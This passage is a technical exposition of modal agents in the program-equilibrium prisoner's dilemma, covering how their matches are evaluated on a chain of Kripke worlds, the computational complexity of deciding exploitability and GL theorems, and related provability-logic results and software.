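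At world 0, □⊥ is true, so the formula ¬□⊥ → ¬r is true as well. PrudentBot's second test therefore still succeeds at world 1. At world 1, □⊥ is false and r is true, so the formula is false and the test fails from world 2 on. The marks at world 3 are the same as at world 2, so the procedure stops there. PrudentBot defects and CooperateBot cooperates.

The next table gives the actions in several matches, with the first-named agent's action first.

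| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot, DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot, PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot, CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 because everything is provable there, including the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. At world 1, FairBot's box is true only if DefectBot cooperates at world 0. DefectBot defects there, so FairBot defects at world 1.

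PrudentBot's match against FairBot depends on FairBot's match against DefectBot, because PrudentBot's second test uses the formula ¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB). This formula holds at world 0 because □⊥ holds there, and from world 1 on because FairBot defects against DefectBot. The corresponding formula also holds at every world when PrudentBot plays itself, since PrudentBot, like FairBot, cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 and defects afterwards.

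The chain also shows why two FairBots cannot both defect. If either defected at any world, there would be a lowest world where one did. But a FairBot defects at a world only if its opponent defects at some lower world. This is the earlier argument for Löb's axiom, applied to a match.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* uses worlds differently. It assumes that an agent defects and counts how many worlds deep one must go to reach a contradiction. The count is two for Payor's version of FairBot and four for the original. World-by-world evaluation does not show this difference, because two agents of either kind cooperate with each other from world 0 on.

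### Why the last value is the real one

Every world on the chain involves a false supposition, so the procedure's answer is not obviously correct. The proof that it is correct has two parts.

The procedure computes the values of the letterless solution given by the fixed-point theorem. GL proves that this solution satisfies the match equation, so the equation holds at every world. At world 0 all the boxes are true, so the equation allows only one value. At each later world, the values at the worlds below it determine the boxes, so the equation again allows only one value, which is the one the procedure computes.

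Second, the settled value of each box is its real truth value. Suppose □A is a box whose letters have been replaced with their letterless solutions. □A is really true if PA proves A. By Solovay's theorem, PA proves A exactly when GL does, which means that A holds at every world on the chain. If A does hold at every world, □A is never false, and if A fails at some world, □A is false at every higher one. An agent's real action depends only on which of its boxes are really true, so its settled action is its real action.

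The table also shows how strong a theory one needs to prove the outcome. If an action changes for the last time at world n, with n at least 1, then PA+n proves what the agent does but PA+(n − 1) does not, because the extra axiom of PA+n, ¬□ⁿ⊥, holds only at world n and above. If the action never changes, PA itself proves it. PrudentBot's action against CooperateBot last changes at world 2, so proving that PrudentBot defects requires PA+2. LaVictoire and colleagues note that for any two of their agents, some PA+n settles what they do to each other.

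### How long it takes

Suppose that the equations contain B different boxed formulas. Two facts limit how many worlds the procedure has to visit.

- A box can change only once, from true to false. After A has failed at some world, every higher world sees that world, so □A is false at all of them.
- The marks at one world determine the marks at the next. If two successive worlds have the same marks, then so do all the worlds above them.

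At least one box must therefore become false at every step until the procedure stops. There are only B boxes, so the marks have settled by world B.

The first fact alone does not give this bound. If FairBot faces an opponent that cooperates at worlds 0 to 999 and defects from then on, FairBot's only box changes once, but not until world 1,001. An opponent whose formula is as simple as FairBot's cannot behave this way, because the delay has to come from the boxes in the opponent's own formula.

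At each world, the procedure evaluates every part of every formula once, so the work at one world is roughly proportional to s, the total length of all the equations. There are at most B + 1 worlds to evaluate, and B is no larger than s, so the total work grows at most in proportion to s².

Reference agents make s larger, but not by too much. Let X's group be X together with all the agents it consults, directly or through other reference agents, and define Y's group in the same way. X's formula can refer to what Y does against members of X's group, and Y's formula can refer to what X does against members of Y's group. Expanding these matches only produces matches between a member of X's group and a member of Y's group, so if the groups have a and b members, there are at most a × b matches. For two PrudentBots the limit is four, since each group consists of PrudentBot and DefectBot.

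If the formulas in the two groups have total lengths L and M, each formula in X's group occurs in at most b matches and each formula in Y's group in at most a. This gives

s ≤ bL + aM ≤ 2LM,

because a group cannot have more members than its formulas have symbols. The work is at most proportional to L²M², so predicting a match between two modal agents is in PTIME.

This bound depends on evaluating each smaller match only once. Suppose X and Y each have rank 10, with a line of ten reference agents in which each agent consults only the next. There are 11 × 11 = 121 matches. A program that solved smaller matches again whenever it needed them, instead of storing the results, would reach the match between the two lowest agents by 184,756 different routes.

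### WaitFairBot

An agent can take a long time to settle if its formula contains many nested boxes. Barasz and colleagues define a family of such agents, called WaitFairBot, with one member for each number K:

WFB_K(Y) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → Y(WFB_K)).

WFB_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. Although PA+K is in fact consistent, the consistency condition matters because it makes WFB_K defect at every world from 0 to K, which affects what other agents can prove about it.

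The table shows what happens for K = 5, with q standing for the opponent's action.

| | Worlds 0 to 4 | World 5 | World 6 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⁵⊥ | true | false | false |
| □⁶⊥ | true | true | false |
| □(¬□⁵⊥ → q) against CooperateBot | true | true | true |
| WFB₅ against CooperateBot | D | D | C |
| □(¬□⁵⊥ → q) against FairBot | true | true | false |
| WFB₅ against FairBot | D | D | D |

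WFB₅ defects against CooperateBot at worlds 0 to 5 and cooperates from world 6 on, so its real action is to cooperate. Someone who stopped during the first six worlds because the actions weren't changing would wrongly predict defection. The boxes keep changing, though: □⊥ becomes false at world 1, □□⊥ at world 2, and so on, up to □⁶⊥ at world 6. This is why the stopping rule refers to the boxes. The match also shows that the bound of B steps is nearly the best possible, since the equation has seven different boxed formulas and settles at world 6.

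Against FairBot, the delay prevents cooperation. FairBot cooperates at world 0 and then defects, because WFB₅ defected at world 0. By world 5, when WFB₅'s second condition begins to depend on FairBot's action, FairBot is already defecting.

Barasz and colleagues state more generally that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WFB_K if K is large enough. They left out the proof because it was too long for its section, but outlined it in a footnote. One can complete the proof using the chain, as follows.

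1. Let Y be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot, and choose K large enough for Y's action against DefectBot to have settled by world K.
2. At worlds 0 to K, WFB_K defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does. Y's action at a world depends only on what its opponent does at lower worlds, so at world K it treats WFB_K as it treats DefectBot, and defects.
3. The formula ¬□ᴷ⊥ → Y(WFB_K) therefore fails at world K, so the box around it is false at every higher world. WFB_K never cooperates with Y.

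The same argument applies when WFB_K plays itself, so for K = 5 it defects against its own copy. Barasz and colleagues use this family of agents to show that every modal agent has limited predictive power and can do badly against opponents that are slow enough.

WaitFairBot also shows that the running time depends on how the formulas are written. Written out in full, □ᴷ⁺¹⊥ has K + 1 boxes, and the number of worlds to evaluate grows in proportion to the formula's length. But "WaitFairBot with K = 1,000,000" also completely describes an agent, and a million has only 20 binary digits. The procedure would have to go past world 1,000,000 to find that this agent cooperates with CooperateBot. Each additional binary digit roughly doubles the number of worlds, so the work grows exponentially with the length of the short description.

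A better program can avoid this delay by treating □ᴷ⊥ as a single item and skipping the worlds at which nothing else changes. This works because □ᴷ⊥ is true below world K and false from world K on, whatever the agents do.

### Reading off the solution

Once the actions have settled, it is easy to write a letterless formula that solves the match equation, because □ⁿ⊥ holds at exactly worlds 0 to n − 1. If an agent cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 and then defects, the solution is □□⊥, the formula found earlier for PrudentBot's action against CooperateBot. For WFB₅ against CooperateBot, the solution is ¬□⁶⊥. If an agent cooperates only from world a to world b − 1, the solution is ¬□ᵃ⊥ ∧ □ᵇ⊥. If it cooperates during several separate stretches, the solution joins one such formula for each stretch with "or".

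The result is the solution because it has the right value at every world on the chain, and GL proves any two letterless formulas equivalent if they agree at every world.

The solution is also short. An action can change only when a box changes, which happens at most B times, so there are at most about B/2 stretches of cooperation. Each stretch needs a formula of length at most proportional to B. For B = 20, the whole solution has fewer than 500 symbols, not counting brackets. The exponentially long fixed points described earlier do not arise here.

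Arbital gives an example in which both agents change their actions. One of them is FairBot. The other, called V here, cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates:

V(Y) ↔ ¬□Y(V).

| World | □V(FB) | □FB(V) | FairBot | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | true | D | D |
| 2 | false | false | D | C |
| 3 | false | false | D | C |

FairBot defects from world 1 onward because V defects at world 0. V cooperates from world 2 onward because FairBot defects at world 1. In reality, then, V cooperates and FairBot defects. Proving that V cooperates requires PA+2, but FairBot searches only for proofs in PA, so it defects and earns the highest payoff even though it isn't designed to exploit other agents.

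According to the table, the solution for V's action is ¬□□⊥. Arbital derives the equivalent formula ¬(□⊥ ∨ (□□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥)) but then wrongly calls this formula false. It is true because PA does not prove its own inconsistency.

### From Friedman's problem to a computer program

Logicians studied letterless formulas long before anyone used them to describe agents. In 1975, Harvey Friedman published 102 open problems in mathematical logic. The 35th concerned statements built from "PA is consistent" by negation, conjunction and an operation that turns a statement A into "PA together with A is consistent". Friedman asked whether an algorithm could decide which of these statements are true.

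In the notation of GL, "PA together with A is consistent" is written ¬□¬A, so Friedman's statements can be written as letterless formulas. Predicting a match means answering the same question for one such formula, the solution of the match equation.

Boolos announced that the answer was yes in a 1975 notice, listed in MIT Philosophy's *George Boolos, 1940-1996*. His proof followed a year later in *On deciding the truth of certain statements involving the notion of consistency* (Boolos, 1976). It uses a series of basic statements. The first says that PA is consistent (¬□⊥), and each later one says that PA together with the previous statement is consistent (¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on).

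By the corresponding normal form theorem, every letterless formula is equivalent in GL to a combination of formulas □ⁿ⊥, using only "and", "or" and "not". Since PA proves no false statement of this kind, every □ⁿ⊥ with n ≥ 1 is false, so one can decide whether the combination is true by replacing each of these with ⊥ and evaluating the result. For example, □□⊥ → □⊥ becomes ⊥ → ⊥, which is true. GL does not prove the original formula, however, because it fails at world 1.

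Deciding whether GL proves a letterless formula takes polynomial time. Bou and Joosten (2011), in *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard*, credit this result to Chagrov and Rybakov (2002), in *How Many Variables Does One Need to Prove PSPACE-hardness of Modal Logics*. Allowing even one letter makes the problem PSPACE-complete.

Bou and Joosten point out that deciding letterless formulas is PSPACE-complete in K, the minimal modal logic. The same is true of K4, which adds the principle □A → □□A. GL is K4 with Löb's axiom added, so Löb's axiom is what makes letterless formulas easy in GL. It rules out worlds that see themselves, and with it a world's height determines the truth of every letterless formula.

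One can also evaluate a letterless formula part by part instead of world by world. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, does this for a logic with several kinds of box. For GL, the method assigns each part of the formula the set of worlds where it holds. ⊥ gets the empty set, "and" takes the worlds common to two sets, and "not" takes the worlds outside a set. ◇A gets every world above the lowest one where A holds.

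These sets may be infinite, but the program needs only a short code for each. The method requires a formula without unknowns, so it can only check a proposed solution of a match equation. World-by-world evaluation can start from the equation itself, because the truth of a boxed formula at each world depends only on lower worlds.

The program that checked the results of Barasz and colleagues also relied on Kripke frames. Two of the group, Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote it and published it on GitHub as klao/provability. In their announcement, Barasz and colleagues describe it as working for any two "reasonably simple" modal agents.

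### Other games and more players

The same procedure works for games with more than two actions. The forum post *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* defines a modal agent for any finite game with one fully modalized formula for each available action, such that GL proves that exactly one of them holds. At each world, the agent takes the action whose formula is true there.

A match can also have more than two players, but evaluating it may take a lot of computation. If each of n players has a group of m agents, there can be as many as mⁿ smaller matches. This number is polynomial in m for a fixed number of players, but it grows exponentially with the number of players.

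The post uses the chain to prove a result about matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. In the ordinary game, if both players toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy. If the players must instead submit modal agents, no Nash equilibrium exists, even if they may choose their agents at random.

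The proof describes an opponent called PerseveranceBot. At each world, it takes the action that would have beaten the other agent's action at the previous world. A modal agent's action is a combination of boxes, and each box changes at most once, so the agent eventually settles on one action forever, and PerseveranceBot wins from then on.

PerseveranceBot is not a modal agent, because its formula would need to handle infinitely many worlds separately. But for any finite set of opponents, there is a world by which all of them have settled. A version of PerseveranceBot that stops adjusting after that world is a modal agent, and it beats every opponent in the set.

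There are only countably many modal agents, so if a player chooses among them at random, some finite set accounts for at least 99% of the probability, or any other share below 100%. The other player can submit an agent that beats every agent in that set. In an equilibrium, each player would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible.

An agent's behaviour at low worlds can also carry a message. The post shows that players who choose their agents independently can still achieve any joint probability distribution over their actions. The first player chooses a combination of actions at random and submits an agent whose behaviour at low worlds encodes the choice. The other players' agents decode the choice and act on it. The encoded behaviour never occurs in reality, but the first agent's formula determines it, so the other agents can reason about it.

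The post lets agents randomise to restore an equilibrium in matching pennies. Each agent chooses among finitely many probability distributions according to what PA proves about its opponents' probabilities. The probabilities must be algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients). The agents may test only polynomial inequalities between them. PA can decide all such inequalities, so one can still evaluate these matches world by world.

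## Questions about every possible opponent

World-by-world evaluation needs a formula for each player, but a claim about every opponent, such as "this agent is unexploitable", provides a formula for only one. If X is a rank-0 agent with formula φ, its action against an unknown opponent is φ(p), where p stands for the statement that the opponent cooperates with X. Nothing determines p, so a single chain of worlds does not cover all the cases. The same problem arises in checking whether two agents always act alike. Answering such questions requires deciding whether GL proves formulas that contain a free letter.

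### GL with letters

To find out whether GL proves A, one can search for a world where A fails:

1. Try every way of marking the parts of A true or false that respects the connectives and makes A false.
2. For each box □B marked false, there must be a lower world where B is false. Choose a lowest such world, so that □B is true there. For every box □C already marked true, both C and □C must also be true there.
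3. Search for each of these worlds in the same way, one after another, and erase the work on one before starting the next.

Once a box is true, it stays true at all lower worlds, and each step down makes at least one more box true. So if A has k boxes, the search goes at most k steps deep. The program stores only the current branch, so it needs only polynomial memory, although it may have to try exponentially many branches. Mikec, Pakhomov and Vuković (2018), in *Complexity of the interpretability logic IL*, give an algorithm of this kind for IL, which is richer than GL. Restricted to GL, their algorithm is very close to a method of Boolos's.

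Deciding GL is also at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. According to Pakhomov, Richard Ladner proved this for several other modal logics in 1977, and it is easy to prove for GL too. A short formula with letters can force a tree with exponentially many worlds, which can represent all the possible outcomes of a long series of "for every" and "there is" choices.

A rank-0 agent's formula has only one letter, which might seem to make matters easier. It does not. Chagrov and Rybakov proved that GL remains PSPACE-complete with a single letter, and so did Švejdar, in *The decision problem of provability logic with only one atom*. Rybakov and Shcherbakov (2025), in *Logics with the axiom of convergence*, list GL among the logics that need exactly one letter to be this hard, together with S4, the usual logic of necessity. (Mikec and his co-authors say in their introduction that the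 letterless formulas of GL are PSPACE-complete as well. This is a slip, since world-by-world evaluation decides them in polynomial time.)

### Unexploitable by anyone

GL describes what PA can prove, but whether an agent is exploitable depends on what is true. FairBot is unexploitable because □p → p is true for every sentence p, yet GL does not prove □p → p. Solovay's 1976 paper contains a second theorem that deals with truth. Let GLS be the logic whose theorems are

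- all theorems of GL,
- all formulas □A → A,
- everything that follows from these by inferring B from A and A → B.

GLS has no rule for inferring □A from A. If it did, the theorem □⊥ → ⊥ would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), which means that PA proves its own consistency. Solovay showed that a formula is a theorem of GLS exactly when it is true no matter which arithmetical sentences replace its letters.

The condition for a rank-0 agent X to be unexploitable follows in four steps.

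1. An opponent Z exploits X if φ(Z(X)) is true and Z(X) is false.
2. Any arithmetical sentence S can take the place of Z(X), because there is an agent that ignores its input and cooperates if and only if S is true.
3. X is therefore unexploitable exactly when φ(S) → S is true for every sentence S.
4. By Solovay's second theorem, this holds exactly when φ(p) → p is a theorem of GLS.

Solovay also reduced GLS to GL. If □B₁, …, □Bₖ are all the boxed formulas that occur in A, then A is a theorem of GLS exactly when GL proves

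(□B₁ → B₁) ∧ … ∧ (□Bₖ → Bₖ) → A.

This formula is at most about 2k + 1 times as long as A, so a program that decides GL in polynomial space can decide whether X is unexploitable.

For example, φ(p) is □□p for the agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The boxed formulas are □□p and □p, and the formula to test is (□□p → □p) ∧ (□p → p) → (□□p → p). This is a tautology, so the agent is unexploitable.

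An agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects, so that φ(p) is ¬□¬p, fails the test. DefectBot can't exploit this agent, since PA proves that DefectBot defects. But an opponent that cooperates if and only if □⊥ is true can. This opponent defects, but PA cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving that PA is consistent. The agent therefore cooperates and gets 0.

A program that always halts cannot exploit an agent in this second way, because if it returns D, PA can prove this by checking the computation step by step. Some opponent that always halts can therefore exploit X exactly when φ(⊥) is true, which means that DefectBot exploits X. The harder cases are opponents that, like modal agents, depend on facts PA may be unable to prove or disprove.

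### Why this question is as hard as GL

For agents in general, no method of deciding exploitability can do fundamentally better than deciding GL. Each formula A(p) with one letter defines a rank-0 agent X_A with the formula ¬□A(p), which cooperates if PA does not prove A(p). X_A is exploitable exactly when A is not a theorem of GL.

If GL proves A, then PA proves A(S) for every sentence S. X_A therefore defects against everyone, and nobody can exploit it.

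If GL does not prove A, there must be a *false* sentence S such that PA does not prove A(S). Solovay's first theorem promises a sentence S for which PA does not prove A(S), and his proof shows that S can be false. Icard and Joosten (2020), in *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations*, outline the construction:

1. Take a tree of worlds where A fails at the root, and add a new root above it.
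2. Define a function f that starts at the new root and looks through all PA proofs in turn. If it finds a proof that it does not end up at some world below its current position, it moves to that world.
3. Let S say that f ends up at one of the original worlds where p is true.

If everything PA proves is true, f never leaves the new root. It moves to a world only if PA proves that it does not end up there, so after every move it would have to move again, but it can move only finitely many times. Therefore S is false, but PA does not prove A(S). X_A then cooperates with the agent that cooperates if and only if S is true, and that agent defects.

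The formula of X_A is only two symbols longer than A, so a fast test for exploitability would also be a fast test for whether a one-letter formula is a theorem of GL. That problem is PSPACE-complete. A program can swap "yes" and "no" at the end without using more memory, so deciding whether a rank-0 agent is unexploitable is PSPACE-complete too.

### Do two agents always act alike?

Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if PA proves, for every opponent, that both take the same action against it. This standard is so strict that two FairBots with different source code can fail it, because an opponent that compares source code can cooperate with one and defect against the other, and the two will then respond differently. A more useful question is whether two rank-0 agents act alike whenever their opponent treats them alike. If their formulas are φ and ψ, PA can prove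 this in every case exactly when GL proves φ(p) ↔ ψ(p).

If GL proves it, then no modal opponent can tell the two agents apart. The proof is by induction on the opponent's rank, starting from rank 0, and uses the uniqueness of fixed points.

Two agents can always take the same action and still be treated differently by some opponent. An agent with the formula □⊥ always defects, just as DefectBot does, but PA cannot prove that it defects. An opponent that cooperates if PA proves "you defect against CooperateBot" therefore cooperates with DefectBot and defects against the □⊥ agent.

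Comparing formulas in this way is also PSPACE-complete. An agent with the formula □A(p) is equivalent to CooperateBot exactly when GL proves □A(p), which happens exactly when GL proves A(p). Deciding whether an agent is equivalent to CooperateBot can therefore be as hard as deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula with one propositional letter.

### When every opponent is a modal agent

The opponent built from Solovay's construction is an arithmetical formula, but usually not a modal agent. If every player must be a modal agent, fewer sentences can replace p, and the problem becomes easier.

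Suppose a modal agent Z exploits a rank-0 agent X. The sentence Z(X) is equivalent to some letterless formula L. An agent that ignores its input and cooperates if and only if L is true is also a modal agent, and it also exploits X. So it is enough to look for a false L that makes φ(L) true.

On the chain of worlds, L is simply a record of where p is true. Because L is false in reality, p must be false from some world on. Below that point any pattern is possible, since, as Icard and Joosten point out, each world n has a formula that holds there and nowhere else on the chain: ¬□ⁿ⊥ ∧ □ⁿ⁺¹⊥. They also show that the formulas PA proves under every letterless substitution form a known logic, GL.3. It adds to GL the axiom

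□(□A → B) ∨ □((B ∧ □B) → A),

which rules out branching. For rank-0 agents facing modal opponents, only chains matter.

An exploiting pattern might in principle be very long, but one can always shorten it:

1. Start with a pattern for which φ is true and p is false at all sufficiently high worlds.
2. For each boxed formula □C in φ that becomes false somewhere on the chain, mark the lowest world where C is false. If φ has k boxes, this marks at most k worlds.
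3. Delete every unmarked world below the point where p and all the boxes have settled, and renumber the rest.

Every part of φ keeps its value at the worlds that remain. A true box stays true because its world now sees fewer worlds, and a false box stays false because its world still sees the marked one. This leaves a pattern of at most k values for p, followed by "false" forever.

Those k values are a certificate that X is exploitable, and anyone can check them in polynomial time by evaluating φ along the chain. Exploitability by modal agents is therefore in NP, and unexploitability is in coNP.

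It is also coNP-complete. Given a propositional formula with letters x₁, …, xₙ, we can represent each xᵢ by the truth value of p at world i. At high worlds, ¬□¬(p ∧ ¬□ⁱ⊥ ∧ □ⁱ⁺¹⊥) is true exactly when p is true at world i. Replacing each xᵢ with this formula gives a rank-0 agent that some modal agent can exploit exactly when the original formula is satisfiable. Propositional satisfiability is the standard NP-complete problem.

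### Agents that only outsiders can exploit

An agent can be safe against every modal agent and still be exploitable. Let X cooperate if PA together with the axiom □⊥ neither proves nor refutes that the opponent cooperates:

φ(p) = ¬□(□⊥ → p) ∧ ¬□(□⊥ → ¬p).

On the chain, □⊥ is true only at world 0. From world 1 on, the first box is true if p is true at world 0, and the second is true if p is false there. One of them is always true, so X defects against every modal agent.

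An opponent outside the modal agents exploits X. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, state Rosser's form of Gödel's first theorem, which says that every consistent theory with enough arithmetic and axioms a program can recognise leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted. PA with the axiom □⊥ is consistent, because PA does not prove ¬□⊥, so it leaves some sentence S undecided. It also leaves ¬S undecided, and either S or ¬S is false. The agent that cooperates if and only if this false sentence is true defects against X, while X cooperates.

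JustBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, is exploitable for a different reason. Let p mean that the opponent cooperates with JustBot, and let q mean that it cooperates with FairBot. JustBot is unexploitable if □q → p is always true. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text makes □q true and p false. Every modal agent treats FairBot and JustBot alike, so p and q are equivalent for modal opponents.

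JustBot, which has rank 1, shows why higher ranks need more care. Suppose that X has the formula φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ), where each qᵢ is the opponent's action against a reference agent Yᵢ. If all opponents are allowed and the agents have different source codes, an opponent can look up its input in a list and so play any combination of actions against X and Y₁, …, Yₙ. The letters p, q₁, …, qₙ are then independent, and X is unexploitable exactly when φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ) → p is a theorem of GLS. This test is still in PSPACE.

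With modal opponents, the values of the letters p, q₁, …, qₙ depend on each other. A modal agent can treat X and Y₁ differently at some world only if X and Y₁ acted differently at a lower world. Some pattern of values may therefore make φ true and p false even though no modal agent produces it. The argument that the problem is in coNP relies on every pattern belonging to some opponent, so it does not carry over to higher ranks as it stands.

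### Is FairBot the only agent of its kind?

Sambin's method shows that several differently worded definitions all define FairBot. The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?*, from August 2026, asked whether there is a general reason for this and suggested that FairBot might be the only rank-0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. A reply, worked out with help from the AI model Claude, found that the suggestion is true for formulas without nested boxes but false in general.

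A formula's modal depth is the largest number of boxes nested inside each other. At depth 1, a rank-0 agent can consult only □q, □¬q and □⊥, where q says that its opponent cooperates. GL allows four combinations of these:

| Situation | □q | □¬q | □⊥ | Is it safe to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent | true | true | true | Yes, since this never happens |
| PA proves that the opponent cooperates | true | false | false | Yes |
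| PA proves that the opponent defects | false | true | false | No |
| PA proves neither | false | false | false | No, since the opponent may defect |

Writing an agent's formula amounts to choosing which of the four situations it cooperates in, so there are 2⁴ = 16 agents of depth at most 1. An unexploitable agent must defect in the last two situations, which leaves four agents, with the formulas ⊥, □⊥, □q ∧ ¬□⊥ and □q. The first two always defect in reality. The third defects at world 0, so when it plays a copy of itself, it finds no proof of cooperation at any later world and defects. Only □q, which is FairBot, cooperates with a copy of itself.

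At depth 2, FairBot is no longer unique. The agent □□q, which passed the unexploitability test above, also cooperates with itself, by Löb's theorem. It differs from FairBot because its action against DefectBot is □□⊥ instead of □⊥. The reply also gives the examples of a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 and the agents □ᵏq for every k ≥ 3.

Both FairBot and the □□q agent defect against DefectBot, but PrudentBot treats them differently. It cooperates with FairBot because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. To prove the same of the □□q agent, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency, ¬□□⊥. PrudentBot therefore defects against this agent, and each gets a payoff of 1.

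Barasz and colleagues remark that PrudentBot could cooperate with more agents, without becoming less safe, by using a stronger theory for this test. With PA+2 in place of PA+1, PrudentBot and the □□q agent cooperate. But whichever PA+n it uses, PrudentBot still defects against the □ᵏq agent for every k greater than n.

A later reply in the same discussion connects the rejection with *provable* unexploitability, since a theory that can't prove an agent defects against DefectBot can't prove the agent is unexploitable. This is correct, but it doesn't distinguish the □□q agent from FairBot, because no PA+n proves that FairBot is unexploitable either. To show that FairBot isn't exploited by an opponent that cooperates if and only if □ⁿ⊥ is true, PA+n would have to prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥. Since ¬□ⁿ⊥ follows from its axioms, it would then prove ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥, which is its own consistency. PrudentBot's test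 requires much less than a proof of unexploitability.

The post's author had hoped to list all the different agents by modal depth and then by rank. For each depth the list of rank-0 agents is finite, but it quickly becomes too long to write out. A formula of depth 2 can distinguish eight kinds of lower world, according to whether q is true and which of the four situations holds there. Of the 256 sets of these kinds, 85 can be the set of kinds found below a world in a GL frame. There are therefore 2⁸⁵ different rank-0 agents of depth at most 2, or about 4 × 10²⁵.

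### No agent is best against everyone

Unexploitability rules out only the worst outcome. Barasz and colleagues show that no agent does as well as possible against every opponent. For any agent X, some opponent cooperates with everybody except X. Against this opponent, X gets at most 1, while DefectBot gets 3. Barasz and colleagues compare this to earlier impossibility results by Luca Anderlini and David Canning for players that are Turing machines.

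That opponent recognises X by its source code, which a modal agent can't do. But modal agents can single each other out by their behaviour. TrollBot (TB) cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot:

TB(Y) ↔ □Y(DB).

TrollBot rewards exactly the agents that throw away a point against DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against it, while FairBot and PrudentBot get only 1.

The same trick works for any two modal agents X and Y that ever act differently. Suppose that X cooperates with some modal agent W and Y defects against W. Then, for some n, PA+n proves that X cooperates with W. Let Z be the agent that cooperates exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W. Z cooperates with X, so X gets at least 2, and defects against Y, so Y gets at most 1. An agent that instead looks for a proof of defection against W, in a strong enough PA+n, cooperates with Y and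 defects against X. So if two modal agents ever behave differently, each does better than the other against some modal opponent, even if one of them is CooperateBot.

Excluding spiteful opponents does not remove the problem, because WaitFairBot, a variant of FairBot with a delay K, causes trouble without punishing anyone for an arbitrary trait. A modal agent that cooperates with DefectBot gets 0 when it could have got 1 by defecting. One that defects against DefectBot cannot get WaitFairBot to cooperate if K is large enough, so it gets at most 1 against WaitFairBot, where CooperateBot gets 2. Every modal agent therefore does worse than it could against either DefectBot or WaitFairBot.

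JustBot makes it hard to define "best" satisfactorily, not to achieve a high score. It does exactly as well as FairBot against modal agents, so a standard that considers only modal opponents must rank the two equally. But a simple program that compares texts can exploit JustBot.

Barasz and colleagues still regard PrudentBot as "good enough" for the modal agents one might expect to meet, some of which ignore their opponent, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, while others try in earnest to predict it. They do not expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. This is a judgement about which opponents are likely. They list as an open problem how to make it precise by finding a natural standard of optimality that some agents meet and others do not.

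### Software for deciding GL

Programs can already answer these questions for particular agents with short formulas. HOLMS is a library for HOL Light, a system that checks mathematical proofs by computer. *A Modular Proof of Semantic Completeness for Normal Systems*, by Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi, describes the library's main command, which takes a formula and the name of one of seven modal logics, including GL. HOLMS proves the formula if it is a theorem and otherwise constructs a countermodel, a frame with a world where the formula fails.

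*Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) explains how this works for GL. The program starts from the formula and applies rules chosen by its outermost symbol, tracking which worlds are accessible from which others. The search ends with either a proof or a description of a countermodel. The method relies on the fact that GL's theorems are exactly the formulas that hold in all finite frames of the right kind, and HOL Light has also checked the proof of this fact.

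To test whether a rank-0 agent is unexploitable, the formula to enter is the longer one from Solovay's reduction, which adds the assumption □B → B for every □B in φ(p) → p. If this formula has a countermodel, the agent is exploitable, and Solovay's construction turns the countermodel into an opponent that exploits it. A countermodel to φ(p) → p alone does not show this. For FairBot, that formula is □p → p, which GL does not prove, so the program would return a countermodel even though FairBot is safe.

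For long formulas, the time and memory the search needs become important. *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* (2026) notes that simple search methods for proof systems of this general type usually need at least exponential time and memory. It gives a method that needs only polynomial memory for one such system, in which each line of a proof describes a tree of worlds. It also shows that every theorem of GL has a proof in which none of these trees branches.

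Saitou and Noguchi list several other computer-checked programs and proofs for GL, all of which deal with formulas and frames rather than the connection to arithmetic. Solovay's first theorem supplies that connection, and in April 2025 they completed a proof of it in the proof checker Lean. To their knowledge, this is the first computer-checked proof of the theorem. The step from a GL countermodel to a real opponent depends on the theorem.

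## Infinite families, quantifiers and several proof systems

A modal agent consults a finite list of simpler agents, its formula contains no quantifiers, and it searches for proofs only in PA or one of the theories PA+n. Each restriction excludes agents one might want to build. Lifting a restriction sometimes makes outcomes uncomputable and sometimes only slower to compute.

### Families without a simplest member

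Because reference agents must have lower rank, a chain of them always comes to an end. The forum post *Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case* asks what happens if it doesn't. Its example is ProcrastinationBot, an infinite family of agents P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. Pₙ cooperates if PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with the next member of the family:

Pₙ(Y) ↔ □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → Y(Pₙ₊₁)).

When P₀ plays itself, its action depends on what P₀ does against P₁, which depends on what P₁ does against itself, and so on without end.

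The chain of worlds still gives an answer. At world 0 every box is true, so all members of the family cooperate. If they all cooperate at every world below a given world, their boxes are true at that world, so they cooperate there too. By induction, they cooperate at every world.

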